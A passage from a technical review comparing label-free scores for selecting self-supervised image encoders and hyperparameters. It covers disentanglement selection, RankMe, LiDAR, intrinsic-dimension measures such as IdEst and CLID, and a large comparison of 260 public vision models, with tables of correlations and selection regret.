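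The theorem does not rule out success in practice, since a training method might happen to favour the true factors on real data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six regularisation strengths, seven data sets of simple images and 50 random seeds for each combination. All were variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a few numbers (here, ten) and reconstruct it from them. Because the true factors were known, the researchers could use six label-based measures to assess how well each model had separated them.

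The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these measures on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Runs with poor settings often beat runs with good ones because they had a luckier seed.

Locatello and colleagues then tried to pick good models without labels, using quantities such as the reconstruction error, the training objective and a measure of dependence between the numbers in the representation. Some of these correlated with disentanglement in some cases, but not consistently. They also tried using labels to choose settings on one data set and reusing those settings elsewhere. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when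 the measure was different as well.

This is strong evidence against the scores they tried, but they did not try rank scores, and disentanglement is a different goal from downstream performance. Better disentanglement did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer labels, so a score that picked out the most disentangled model might still be a poor guide for a developer with a later task in mind.

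### Agreement between runs

Locatello and colleagues also did not test whether separate training runs agree with each other. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, built a score on this idea, called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking. They assume that disentangled representations of the same data are all alike, apart from the order and sign of their numbers, while entangled ones differ from run to run. The score works as follows:

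1. Train many models with each group of settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Compare each model with others from its group, measuring how strongly each number in one representation is related to each number in the other.
3. Give a pair a high score if every informative number has one strong match and no others.
4. Take the median over all of a model's pairs as its score.

This is consistent with the theorem because it relies on a bias in the training method. Duan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual way of building variational autoencoders pushes them to separate factors by how much each affects the reconstruction. Different runs therefore tend to learn the same factors.

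They tested the score on 5,400 models, reusing models and labelled results from Locatello and colleagues for two of the three data sets. Its average Spearman correlation with four labelled measures was 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The labelled measures had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so agreement between runs matched them nearly as well as they matched each other, without using labels. A correlation of 0.6 gives about 60% of the oracle's average gain, by the best-of-n calculation above.

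The score also predicted some downstream results. It had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of a classifier built on the representation, compared with 0.72 for the labelled measures, and a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned a task.

However, agreement between models can mislead. A single good model among many bad ones gets a low score because its representation doesn't match theirs. The score also doesn't penalise models that miss some of the factors, and Duan and colleagues report that such models often score higher than ones that find them all. This is a serious problem when a later task depends on a missing factor. A search for high agreement could plausibly favour settings that make every run learn the same few easy factors.

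The method also takes a lot of compute, since it requires several training runs for each setting. Its correlation with one labelled measure was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. That many runs is practical for small autoencoders but much less so for large encoders. Researchers still use the idea on small models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses agreement between seeds to choose settings, and reports that this agreement typically rises and falls with how well the models recover known concepts.

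## Does comparing views of the same input repair the rank score?

The noise features in the earlier example raise the RankMe score because RankMe uses only one view of each image. Comparing two views of the same image would reveal the noise, since pure noise changes between views while useful features stay roughly the same. LiDAR (Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank) is based on this idea.

Linear discriminant analysis is an old statistical method that finds the directions along which labelled classes differ most, relative to the spread inside each class. Thilak and colleagues use it without labels by treating every image as a class of its own, with altered views of the image as its members. The calculation has six steps:

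1. Take n images, make q views of each with the same alterations as in training, and compute the features e of every view.
2. Average the features over the views of each image x to get μₓ, and over all images to get μ.
3. Compute the covariance between images, Σ_b = E[(μₓ − μ)(μₓ − μ)ᵀ].
4. Compute the covariance within images, Σ_w = E[(e − μₓ)(e − μₓ)ᵀ] + δI. The small constant δ ensures that the matrix has an inverse.
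5. Whiten the first by the second, Σ = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2). Each eigenvalue λₖ of Σ is a ratio of variance between images to variance within them.
6. Take the effective rank of these ratios: LiDAR = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The result cannot exceed n, the number of images, so Thilak and colleagues recommend using more images than features. For I-JEPA they used 1,000 images with 50 views each. Computing the features took 97 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for RankMe on 10,000 images, and the rest of the calculation took less than a second for either score.

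Whitening also solves most of the rescaling problem. An invertible map changes both covariances in the same way, so the ratios would stay the same without δ. In the earlier example, dividing one of two features by 100 lowered RankMe from 2 to 1.06. If each feature also varies between views with a variance of 0.1 before the division, LiDAR stays at 2 when δ is negligible but falls to 1.33 when δ is 0.0001. Kakati notes that the LiDAR paper does not give a value for δ, so two people could compute different scores for the same encoder.

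### Useless features that stay the same

Take the ten useful features from the noise example, with a variance of 1 between images and 0.1 between views of one image. Each has a ratio of about 10. Now add 90 useless features that also have a variance of 1, and set δ to 0.0001. With plenty of images and views, the scores are:

| Features added | Ratio for each added feature | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
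| None | – | 10 | 10 |
| 90 that change at random with every view | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 90 that are as stable across views as the useful ones | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 that are identical in every view | 10,000 | 100 | 90 |

Random noise has no effect on LiDAR, but useless features count in full if they are stable across views. In the last row, they account for nearly the whole score. Adding one perfectly stable feature instead of 90 would lower LiDAR from 10 to 1.08, because that feature's ratio would be far larger than the others. Stable, useless features can therefore raise or lower the score.

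Training can produce such features. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, attached a random number to each image as extra channels and kept it the same in both views. The number is unrelated to the picture, but it makes the views easy to match. They found that a few bits of easily learned shared information can suppress other features or even stop the encoder from learning them. They did not compute LiDAR, which would presumably count the directions that encode the number, because these differ between images but not between views of the same image.

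What LiDAR treats as irrelevant depends on how the views were designed. For example, LiDAR counts colour when the views are only cropped, because cropping leaves colour much the same, but gives it less weight when the alterations also distort colour, even if a later task needs it. The shuffling argument also applies to LiDAR, because neither covariance changes if all the views of an image move together.

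The noise result also relies on having many views. An average over q views still contains 1/q of the noise variance, so unless the calculation corrects for this, each noise feature has a ratio of 1/q instead of 0. In the second row of the table, LiDAR would be about 11.4 with 50 views per image and 15.9 with ten. An encoder that produced only noise would score close to the maximum, because its ratios would be about equal and LiDAR depends only on how evenly the ratios are spread, not how large they are.

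### I-JEPA: the correlation and the choice

I-JEPA has two encoders. The student makes the predictions, and the teacher, a slowly updated average of past students, supplies the features it predicts. Thilak and colleagues computed LiDAR for both encoders. They also introduced augmented RankMe, which is RankMe computed on altered views.

In a grid search, they varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the sizes of the visible and hidden regions, one at a time. In a random search, they drew 20 combinations of all these settings. The table gives each score's Kendall's tau against linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and the accuracy of the model it ranked first:

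| Score | Grid: tau | Grid: chosen model | Random: tau | Random: chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.58 | 56.8% | 0.83 | 53.4% |
| Augmented RankMe, student | 0.75 | 67.9% | 0.90 | 53.4% |
| Augmented RankMe, teacher | 0.57 | 56.8% | 0.85 | 53.4% |
| LiDAR, student | 0.82 | 67.9% | 0.84 | 61.2% |
| LiDAR, teacher | 0.68 | 65.1% | 0.86 | 66.9% |
| Oracle | – | 70.6% | – | 69.0% |

In the grid search, LiDAR on the student branch clearly beats ordinary RankMe, but much of the improvement comes from using different features rather than from comparing views. RankMe used the encoder's output for unaltered images, while augmented RankMe and LiDAR both used the features that enter the training loss, computed on masked images. Changing the features alone raised RankMe's tau on the student branch from 0.58 to 0.75, about 70% of the total gain, and led to the same final choice as LiDAR.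 The fair comparison for LiDAR is therefore with augmented RankMe, and in the grid search LiDAR's correlation is modestly higher.

In the random search, as described earlier, augmented RankMe had the highest correlation but a large selection regret. LiDAR on the teacher branch had a regret of only 2.1 points. One bad choice at the top barely lowers tau. For example, if a score ordered 20 models perfectly except for moving the tenth-best to the top, only nine of the 190 pairs would be wrong and tau would still be 0.91.

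The pool probably also contained many easy pairs. In the grid search, the correlations cover checkpoints saved throughout training, so separating early checkpoints from late ones raises a score's correlation. The random search seems to do the same. Its reported tau of 0.8989 is impossible with exactly 20 models and no ties, where the nearest possible values are 0.8947 and 0.9053, so the pool must have had a different number of points.

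Thilak and colleagues found that the effective rank of I-JEPA's features, which RankMe measures, rises quickly early in training and then drops, and that accuracy peaks far from the point of highest rank. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe score could therefore mean choosing an undertrained one. LiDAR starts low and climbs more steadily with accuracy.

LiDAR's good choice in the random search also depended on using the right branch. The student branch did better in the grid search, so a developer relying on that result would have used the student branch again and had a regret of 7.8 points. They could not have determined from the unlabelled data that they should switch branches.

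The large regret is also specific to ImageNet. On five other data sets, RankMe's choice averaged 73.2%, the ImageNet oracle's 74.9% and LiDAR's 77.3% (teacher branch). RankMe's choice was good for some tasks. It beat the oracle's choice by 7.3 points on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, but trailed it by 10.3 points on SUN397, a set of scenes.

### data2vec, SimCLR and DINO

LiDAR had its clearest success with data2vec, which hides parts of an input and trains a student to predict a teacher's features for the whole input. The results below use the student branch where there is one:

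| Score | data2vec: tau | data2vec: chosen model | SimCLR: tau | SimCLR: chosen model | DINO: tau | DINO: chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.22 | 48.7% | 0.50 | 56.5% | 0.63 | 75.38% |
| Augmented RankMe | 0.28 | 51.5% | 0.58 | 57.8% | – | – |
| LiDAR | 0.55 | 59.4% | 0.82 | 58.9% | 0.72 | 75.38% |
| Oracle | – | 60.4% | – | 59.1% | – | 75.45% |

With data2vec, Augmented RankMe, which uses altered views, removed less than three points of RankMe's 11.7-point regret, while LiDAR removed nearly all of it. However, the checkpoints came from only a handful of training runs, saved every 40 passes through the data. LiDAR's choice also trailed by more on the five other data sets, where it averaged 63.8%, compared with 68.7% for the ImageNet oracle's choice.

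The SimCLR results come from 30 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and temperature. Augmented RankMe reduced the regret from 2.7 points to 1.3, and LiDAR reduced it to 0.2. With DINO, LiDAR had a higher correlation than RankMe, but selecting by either score gave a model 0.07 points less accurate than the best.

### A retest with different results

A later study found much less of an advantage. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, trained new models and let each score choose from all the settings they had tried for a method:

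| Training method | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR | Best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 69.1% |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 63.6% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| I-JEPA, vision transformer | 61.9% | 63.4% | 66.5% |

The average regret is 2.8 points for RankMe and 3.0 for LiDAR. LiDAR did better than RankMe with I-JEPA and one version of DINO, but those gains were smaller than its deficit with VICReg. The pattern reversed on five other data sets, where LiDAR's choice was 3.7 points better than RankMe's with VICReg but more than a point worse with both I-JEPA and the DINO transformer.

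Mordacq and colleagues were testing a competing score of their own, and one choice per pool is noisy evidence. The same is true of the original LiDAR results. Both studies also used LiDAR with methods it was meant to suit. Together, the studies suggest that LiDAR often ranks checkpoints better than RankMe does, but they don't show that it reliably picks a better model.

### The choice of output and views

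Thilak and colleagues report that LiDAR can correlate negatively with accuracy, most clearly when computed on VICReg's high-dimensional embeddings. It worked well on VICReg's representations, although the embeddings would seem the natural place to look for directions that help match views, since the training loss acts on them. As with I-JEPA's two branches, the researchers used labels to find out which output to use.

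The choice of views matters just as much, as Kakati discovered through a mistake. In that study's synthetic images, both views in a training pair had the same shape and energy. LiDAR computed on such views almost entirely missed the decline in the encoders. In all but one of the declining runs, it picked a checkpoint at or after the start of the decline. The median loss in readability (the share of variation in the known factors that a simple readout could explain) was 0.21, no better than taking the last checkpoint. Kakati used only 64 images for 96 features, fewer than Thilak and colleagues recommend, which may have hurt the score.

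Kakati's first version accidentally used groups of views that shared the energy but not the shape. Standard alarm methods applied to that version caught 23 to 25 of 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in 13 healthy runs. With ordinary training views, they caught at most one decline. The accidental version still couldn't measure quality, because its score rose during the decline. Its largest eigenvalue tracked energy, and as energy became harder to read from the features, that eigenvalue shrank and the spectrum became more even. Building such views also requires knowing the factors behind the images, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

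Thilak and colleagues caution that LiDAR is difficult to compare across training methods because each method makes views in its own way. A score based on I-JEPA's masks and one based on SimCLR's colour distortions discount different kinds of variation. Someone choosing among public encoders could apply one set of views to all of them, but this would probably favour encoders trained to ignore those alterations. Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 public models using only scores computed from features alone, so their comparison does not include LiDAR.

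## Do intrinsic dimension and cluster scores do better?

LiDAR needs augmented views of every image, and someone has to choose the augmentations. Like RankMe, intrinsic dimension and cluster scores need only the features. Most of them depend on which images have similar features, so they can respond to curves and clusters that singular values don't capture.

### One number, ten directions

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface near which the features lie. Suppose an encoder records only the time of day at which someone took a photograph, as an angle t, and turns it into ten features:

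cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 5t, sin 5t.

As t runs from one midnight to the next, the features trace a closed curve. A photograph's position on that curve depends only on t, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But if the photographs are spread evenly over the day, the features have equal variance along ten perpendicular directions, and RankMe is 10, the highest possible value.

High rank and low intrinsic dimension can both be useful. Suppose an encoder represents the time of day in a photograph as an angle t. If its only features are cos t and sin t, no flat boundary separates photographs taken around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. from those taken around noon and midnight. Adding cos 2t makes them easy to separate, so spreading the curve over more directions gives a linear probe more features to use. Mordacq and colleagues, whose score IdEst estimates intrinsic dimension, suggest that good encoders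 compress images onto a low-dimensional surface while spreading that surface over many directions. When they trained DINO, RankMe rose and intrinsic dimension fell.

The case for low dimension rests on an upper bound on the error that classifiers make on new images after fitting N training images perfectly. The bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the features. Halving it takes 2^d times as many labelled images, or 32 times as many in five dimensions and over a million times as many in twenty. Evidence also came from networks trained with labels. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues in which the last layer's estimated dimension fell during training as test accuracy rose. When the training labels were noisy, the dimension fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted.

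In theory, intrinsic dimension also avoids RankMe's rescaling problem, because an invertible linear map doesn't change it. But rescaling can still change an estimate made from a limited number of images. For example, dividing one feature by 100 turns an evenly filled square of points into a thin strip. With 20 points, the strip looks like a line, and it takes many more points to show that it has two dimensions.

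### Two estimators and a helix

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are independent and evenly spread at that scale, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows

P(ratio ≤ μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

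d = N / Σᵢ log μᵢ.

A common alternative is to plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ, and take the slope of the line as d.

IdEst uses a minimum spanning tree instead. This is the shortest set of line segments that connects all the points. For n points, its total length L grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). Adding points to a line barely changes the length, while on a flat sheet the length grows as √n. Mordacq and colleagues compute the tree for random subsets of increasing size, taken from 50,000 images, and fit a straight line to log L against log n. If its slope is m, the estimate is

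d = 1 / (1 − m).

This becomes delicate in high dimensions. A slope of 0.95 gives a dimension of 20, and a slope of 0.96 gives 25.

The two estimators give very different estimates for points spaced evenly along a helix, whose true dimension is 1. Every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so its ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Only the end points, with ratios of about 2, contribute to the sum. For 200 points, the maximum-likelihood formula gives about 200/(2 log 2), or 144, and doubling the number of points doubles the estimate. The tree follows the curve, so its length hardly changes as points are added, and the tree-based estimate is close to 1.

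The example is extreme, since real features are never this regular and TwoNN works well for points scattered at random along a helix. It is still relevant because many self-supervised methods are designed to push features apart, which makes the features less independent than TwoNN assumes.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer of an ordinary network to the next. Yet estimates from neighbour distances usually rise through the early layers, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. Across layers, the estimates rose and fell much as the entropy of the eigenvalues did, which is very similar to what a rank score measures.

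Schulte and Rügamer tested estimators based on neighbour distances, so their experiments don't show whether the tree estimator has the same problem. An estimate can also rank encoders well even if it isn't the true dimension. But then the N^(−1/d) bound no longer explains why a lower value should be better, and the case for the score depends on how well it works in experiments.

### IdEst on public models and new training runs

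Mordacq and colleagues computed IdEst for 33 public models trained with 14 methods, including some models trained on images with captions. Models with a lower estimated dimension tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and three other data sets (Kendall's tau around −0.6, Spearman's rho around −0.8). IdEst computed on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other data sets.

On ImageNet alone, tau was −0.55 for IdEst and 0.39 for RankMe. (The signs differ because a lower IdEst score is better.) IdEst therefore put about 78% of pairs in the right order, and RankMe about 70%. One reason for RankMe's weaker result is that it depends on the number of features. The largest DINOv3 model had a far higher rank than the next largest, although their accuracies were close, at 88.4% and 87.2%. Two measures of uniformity, including Wang and Isola's, did not correlate consistently with accuracy.

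IdEst was tested on 33 models, but many are different sizes of the same system, and six are versions of DINOv2. The evidence is therefore weaker than 33 independent models would provide. Models trained with captions, such as CLIP, departed most from the trend.

For hyperparameter selection, Mordacq and colleagues chose the run with the lowest estimated dimension. The table adds α-ReQ and IdEst to the earlier comparison of RankMe and LiDAR on the same four pools, and gives the selection regret on ImageNet in percentage points:

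| Training method | α-ReQ | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| I-JEPA, vision transformer | 17.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 12.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

IdEst has the lowest average regret, but its advantage over RankMe comes from I-JEPA. Without that row, average regret would be 2.2 for RankMe and 2.7 for IdEst. In the search over VICReg's learning rate, choosing by IdEst gave a run with 62.3% accuracy, just above the worst run's 62.2%. Choosing by RankMe gave the best run, at 66.5%.

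The differences almost disappear on five other data sets. Runs chosen with IdEst averaged 62.5% over the three methods with results there, compared with 62.4% for LiDAR, 62.1% for RankMe and 62.8% for the ImageNet oracle. IdEst is competitive with the older scores for this use, but four pools are too few to show that it is better. For the largest DINOv2 model, IdEst took 13 minutes, while a linear probe took over five hours.

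### CLID, where higher dimension is better

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, also use intrinsic dimension, but they count a *higher* value as better. They argue that a representation needs enough complexity to cover many visual concepts, and that those concepts must also be easy to learn. Their score, CLID, combines the two requirements:

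1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN.
2. Sort the features into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. Lu and colleagues recommend about as many clusters as the square root of the number of images, or 224 clusters for 50,000 images.
3. Treat each image's cluster as its label, and measure how often a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the cluster of images held out from its training set. This is the cluster learnability.
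4. Rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across the pool of models, and add them.

K-means generates the labels in step 3, so no human has to supply them. Arputharaj and colleagues still left CLID out of their comparison, saying that it requires labels.

Lu and colleagues tested CLID on 28 checkpoints, three of them from networks trained with labels. They compared it with accuracy on ImageNet and on seven other data sets, and the results, as Kendall's tau, were:

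| Score | ImageNet | Average of seven other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Cluster learnability alone | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| CLID | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Alignment and uniformity combined | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy with one labelled image per class | – | 0.80 |

Intrinsic dimension is almost useless on its own here but adds a lot when combined with cluster learnability. CLID needs no weights fitted to labelled results, unlike the formula that combined SimSiam's loss with a collapse score. The rotation score, which had correlations above 0.9 among similar models, did much worse in this mixed pool.

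CLID's high correlation with accuracy on ImageNet may be partly due to how Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, since they used a nearest-neighbour classifier much like the one CLID uses. A developer who can label a single image per class would get a better ranking from those labels than from CLID.

Adding rescaled numbers also makes a model's score depend on the rest of the pool. In this invented example, models A, B and C are ordinary encoders, and D is a partly collapsed one that joins the pool later:

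| Model | Cluster learnability | Intrinsic dimension | CLID without D | CLID with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| B | 70% | 15 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| C | 50% | 12 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| D | 80% | 2 | – | 1.00 |

Adding D puts B ahead of A, although neither has changed.

CLID and IdEst disagree about whether higher or lower intrinsic dimension is better, and both have some evidence. Lu and colleagues noticed that lower dimension went with higher accuracy among their three supervised networks, and suggest that networks trained without labels need more complexity. But Arputharaj and colleagues find that lower dimension is generally better across the 260 models in IdEst, most of which were trained without labels. Both could be right if higher dimension helps only among encoders whose clusters are equally learnable. That would explain CLID's success, but it would also mean that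 nobody can interpret intrinsic dimension without also measuring how learnable the clusters are.

### Self-Cluster and diffusion spectral entropy

Two further scores compare the features of every pair of images. Self-Cluster, from Tsitsulin and colleagues, scales each of N feature vectors to length 1 and compares the similarity of pairs with what random directions would give. With the missing square restored to the formula that Arputharaj and colleagues print, it simplifies to

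Self-Cluster = (c − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d),

where c is the average squared cosine similarity between different images and d is here the number of features. The score is 1 if all the features are identical and about 0 if they cover the sphere evenly. Lower is taken as better.

Self-Cluster can fail to detect perfect clusters. Suppose ten features place the images in ten equal, tight clusters at right angles to one another. A tenth of all pairs have a squared similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, so c is about 1/10 and the score is about 0, the same as for an even spread. Self-Cluster is really a spectrum score, because it depends only on the singular values of the scaled features.

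Diffusion spectral entropy turns distances into similarities with a bell-shaped function,

Gᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2s²),

and divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column sums. The score is the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues, after scaling them to add up to 1, and higher is taken as better. The width s matters a great deal. If it is very small, every image resembles only itself and the entropy is near its maximum whatever the encoder has learned. If it is very large, all images look alike and the entropy is near zero. Arputharaj and colleagues show that for wide settings the score depends on the same similarities as Self-Cluster, and the two gave almost exactly opposite rankings in their tests.

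The shuffling argument applies to all the scores in this family too, since it leaves every distance, cluster and spanning tree unchanged.

### Collapse as the best possible score

Ranking encoders by lowest intrinsic dimension rewards encoders that have failed. An encoder that gives every image the same output has a dimension of 0, the lowest possible, although the formulas can't estimate it because the tree has no length and the neighbour distances are all zero. They do work for an encoder that records only an image's average brightness. Its outputs form a line, with an estimated dimension of about 1, so it would rank above almost any useful encoder.

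Low dimension can also be a sign of success. If an encoder maps each of ten classes to its own point, the dimension is again 0, but a probe classifies every image correctly. The bound behind IdEst assumes a classifier that fits the training labels, which can't be checked without labels. The bound doesn't apply to the collapsed encoder, because no classifier can fit those labels when dogs and cats have the same features.

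IdEst's selection rule has no safeguard against this. It picks the run with the lowest dimension and relies on the training methods to prevent collapse. That worked tolerably in the four pools, where the rule avoided the very worst runs. A developer could add a safeguard by first rejecting runs with a low RankMe. This would reject the brightness encoder but not the time-of-day encoder, which can't distinguish dogs from cats but has the highest possible rank and a dimension of 1.

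CLID is partly protected against collapse and random noise because its two parts move in opposite directions. Collapse makes clusters easy to predict but lowers the dimension, while random noise does the reverse. In the example, though, the collapsed model D still beats C because it has the most learnable clusters in the pool. Self-Cluster and diffusion spectral entropy treat collapse as the worst case but, like RankMe, give independent random noise an excellent score.

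People who use these quantities in training usually try to increase them. *T-REGS* (Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues, 2025) trains encoders to lengthen the spanning tree, which keeps features apart. It also penalizes features for leaving a sphere of radius 1, because scaling them all up would otherwise lengthen the tree without limit. This doesn't directly contradict IdEst, because the tree's length for a fixed number of images is different from how quickly it grows as images are added.

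*LDReg* (Huang, Campello and colleagues, 2024) is harder to reconcile with a rule that lower intrinsic dimension is better. It estimates the dimension around each image separately and adds a term to the training loss that raises it. The table gives the average local dimension and the linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. BYOL is a joint-embedding method that predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of its own network.

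| Encoder | Dimension, ordinary training | Accuracy | Dimension, with the added term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 13.3 | 72.9% | 13.7 | 73.0% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 67.6% | 22.3 | 68.5% |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 64.3% | 20.0 | 64.8% |
| SimCLR with tuned settings, ResNet-50 | 24.9 | 67.2% | 26.1 | 67.5% |
| Masked autoencoder, vision transformer | 25.8 | 57.0% | 29.8 | 57.6% |

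Among five encoders with different architectures, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate under ordinary training (Spearman's rho of −0.9). But adding a training term that raised intrinsic dimension made each encoder slightly more accurate, by less than one point. The sample is small, and the added term also raised the effective rank every time, which may be what improved accuracy.

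Still, deliberately changing the dimension is a stronger test than comparing encoders, and here the two give opposite results. The correlation among public models could therefore come largely from other differences between them, such as size and training data. Or accuracy might peak at a moderate dimension that varies with the training method. In that case, a developer who keeps lowering the dimension will eventually pass the peak and won't be able to tell from the unlabelled data where it was.

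## How well do the scores rank hundreds of different models?

Many of the tests so far used pools of a few dozen encoders, and two of these tests led to opposite conclusions about whether intrinsic dimension should be high or low. In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 public vision models. Of these, 209 learned from labels, 32 learned without labels, and 19 did both. The pool includes 64 ResNets, 63 RegNets and 52 ConvNeXts, which are all convolutional networks, and 55 vision transformers. The other 26 are mostly MobileNets, small networks designed for phones.

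The researchers computed each score from the representation and measured accuracy on six sets of images: ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Food-101, Flowers-102, Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images). They used two tests. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the single most similar training image. The other was a least-squares probe, which finds its weights with one formula instead of by gradual training:

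W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Here X contains the image features, with each image's vector scaled to length 1, and Y is the same kind of label table as before. The penalty λ on large weights is tiny (0.001).

Many of the 260 models are closely related. The list includes more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 that differ mainly in training, and counting these as independent evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore grouped models with the same base architecture, number of features and training objective. They redrew whole groups at random 1,000 times and recomputed the correlations each time to see how much they varied. They also corrected for the large number of comparisons. Results that passed these checks are called significant below.

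### All 260 models together

The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and the accuracy of the least-squares probe. An asterisk marks a significant correlation.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60* | −0.63* | −0.37* | −0.76* | −0.18* | −0.21* |
| RankMe | 0.24* | 0.22* | 0.38* | 0.09 | 0.46* | 0.42* |
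| NESum | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.41* | 0.41* | 0.30* | −0.26* |
| Self-Cluster | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.30* | −0.26* | −0.27* | 0.09 |

Intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, is the only score that correlates significantly with accuracy on all six data sets. Models with a lower dimension tend to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varies a lot. If score and accuracy were jointly normal, a correlation of −0.76 would mean that intrinsic dimension ranks about 78% of pairs of models correctly. A correlation of −0.18 would mean 56%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. RankMe's best correlation, 0.46, would mean about 66%.

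Model size does not fully explain the result for intrinsic dimension. After allowing for the number of parameters, Arputharaj and colleagues still found a significant correlation on five of the six data sets. The correlation was −0.67 on ImageNet but almost disappeared on Places-365, at −0.02.

α-ReQ did badly. The correlation between the slope of the spectrum and accuracy ranged from −0.18 to 0.32, with no consistent sign. The theory behind α-ReQ favours slopes near 1, so accuracy should fall as the slope moves away from 1 in either direction. It did not. Among models with slopes below 1, those *further* from 1 were more accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365.

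Many real spectra in the study are nearly flat for most of their length and then drop sharply, rather than following a power law, so the fitted slope depends on which part of the spectrum the line covers. On Flowers-102, the correlation was 0.32 when the fit left out the ten largest eigenvalues and the smallest tenth, but −0.29 when it used roughly the first half of the spectrum. Both results were significant, and the theory does not specify which range to use.

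### How pooling can mislead

A correlation over a mixed pool combines differences within each kind of model with differences between kinds. It can therefore be very different from the correlation within any one kind. In this invented example, three models have a narrow architecture and three have a wide one:

| Model | Number of features | RankMe | RankMe ÷ features | Accuracy, task 1 | Accuracy, task 2 |
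|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow A | 400 | 100 | 25% | 72% | 58% |
| Narrow B | 400 | 200 | 50% | 76% | 56% |
| Narrow C | 400 | 300 | 75% | 80% | 54% |
| Wide A | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Wide B | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Wide C | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 78% | 76% |

On task 1, RankMe orders the models perfectly within each architecture, but rho over all six models is only 0.2 because the wide models have much higher scores without being more accurate. On task 2, higher RankMe scores go with lower accuracy within each architecture, yet the pooled rho is 0.54 because the wide models have both higher scores and higher accuracy.

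Dividing RankMe by the number of features, as Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed, removes much of the difference between the architectures. In the example, it raises the pooled rho on task 1 from 0.2 to 0.83 and lowers it on task 2 from 0.54 to −0.2. Both values are closer to the correlations within each architecture. But the correction works well here partly because all the models of one architecture have the same number of features.

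### RankMe and the width of the network

Grouping the real models by architecture changes the results substantially. Four classes and six data sets give 24 correlations for each score. RankMe's correlations average 0.68 and are significant in every case except vision transformers on ImageNet. Those for intrinsic dimension average −0.41 and are significant in 16 cases, including only two of the six for ResNets. By this count RankMe is clearly ahead within a class, although Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is the most consistent score across architecture classes as well as overall.

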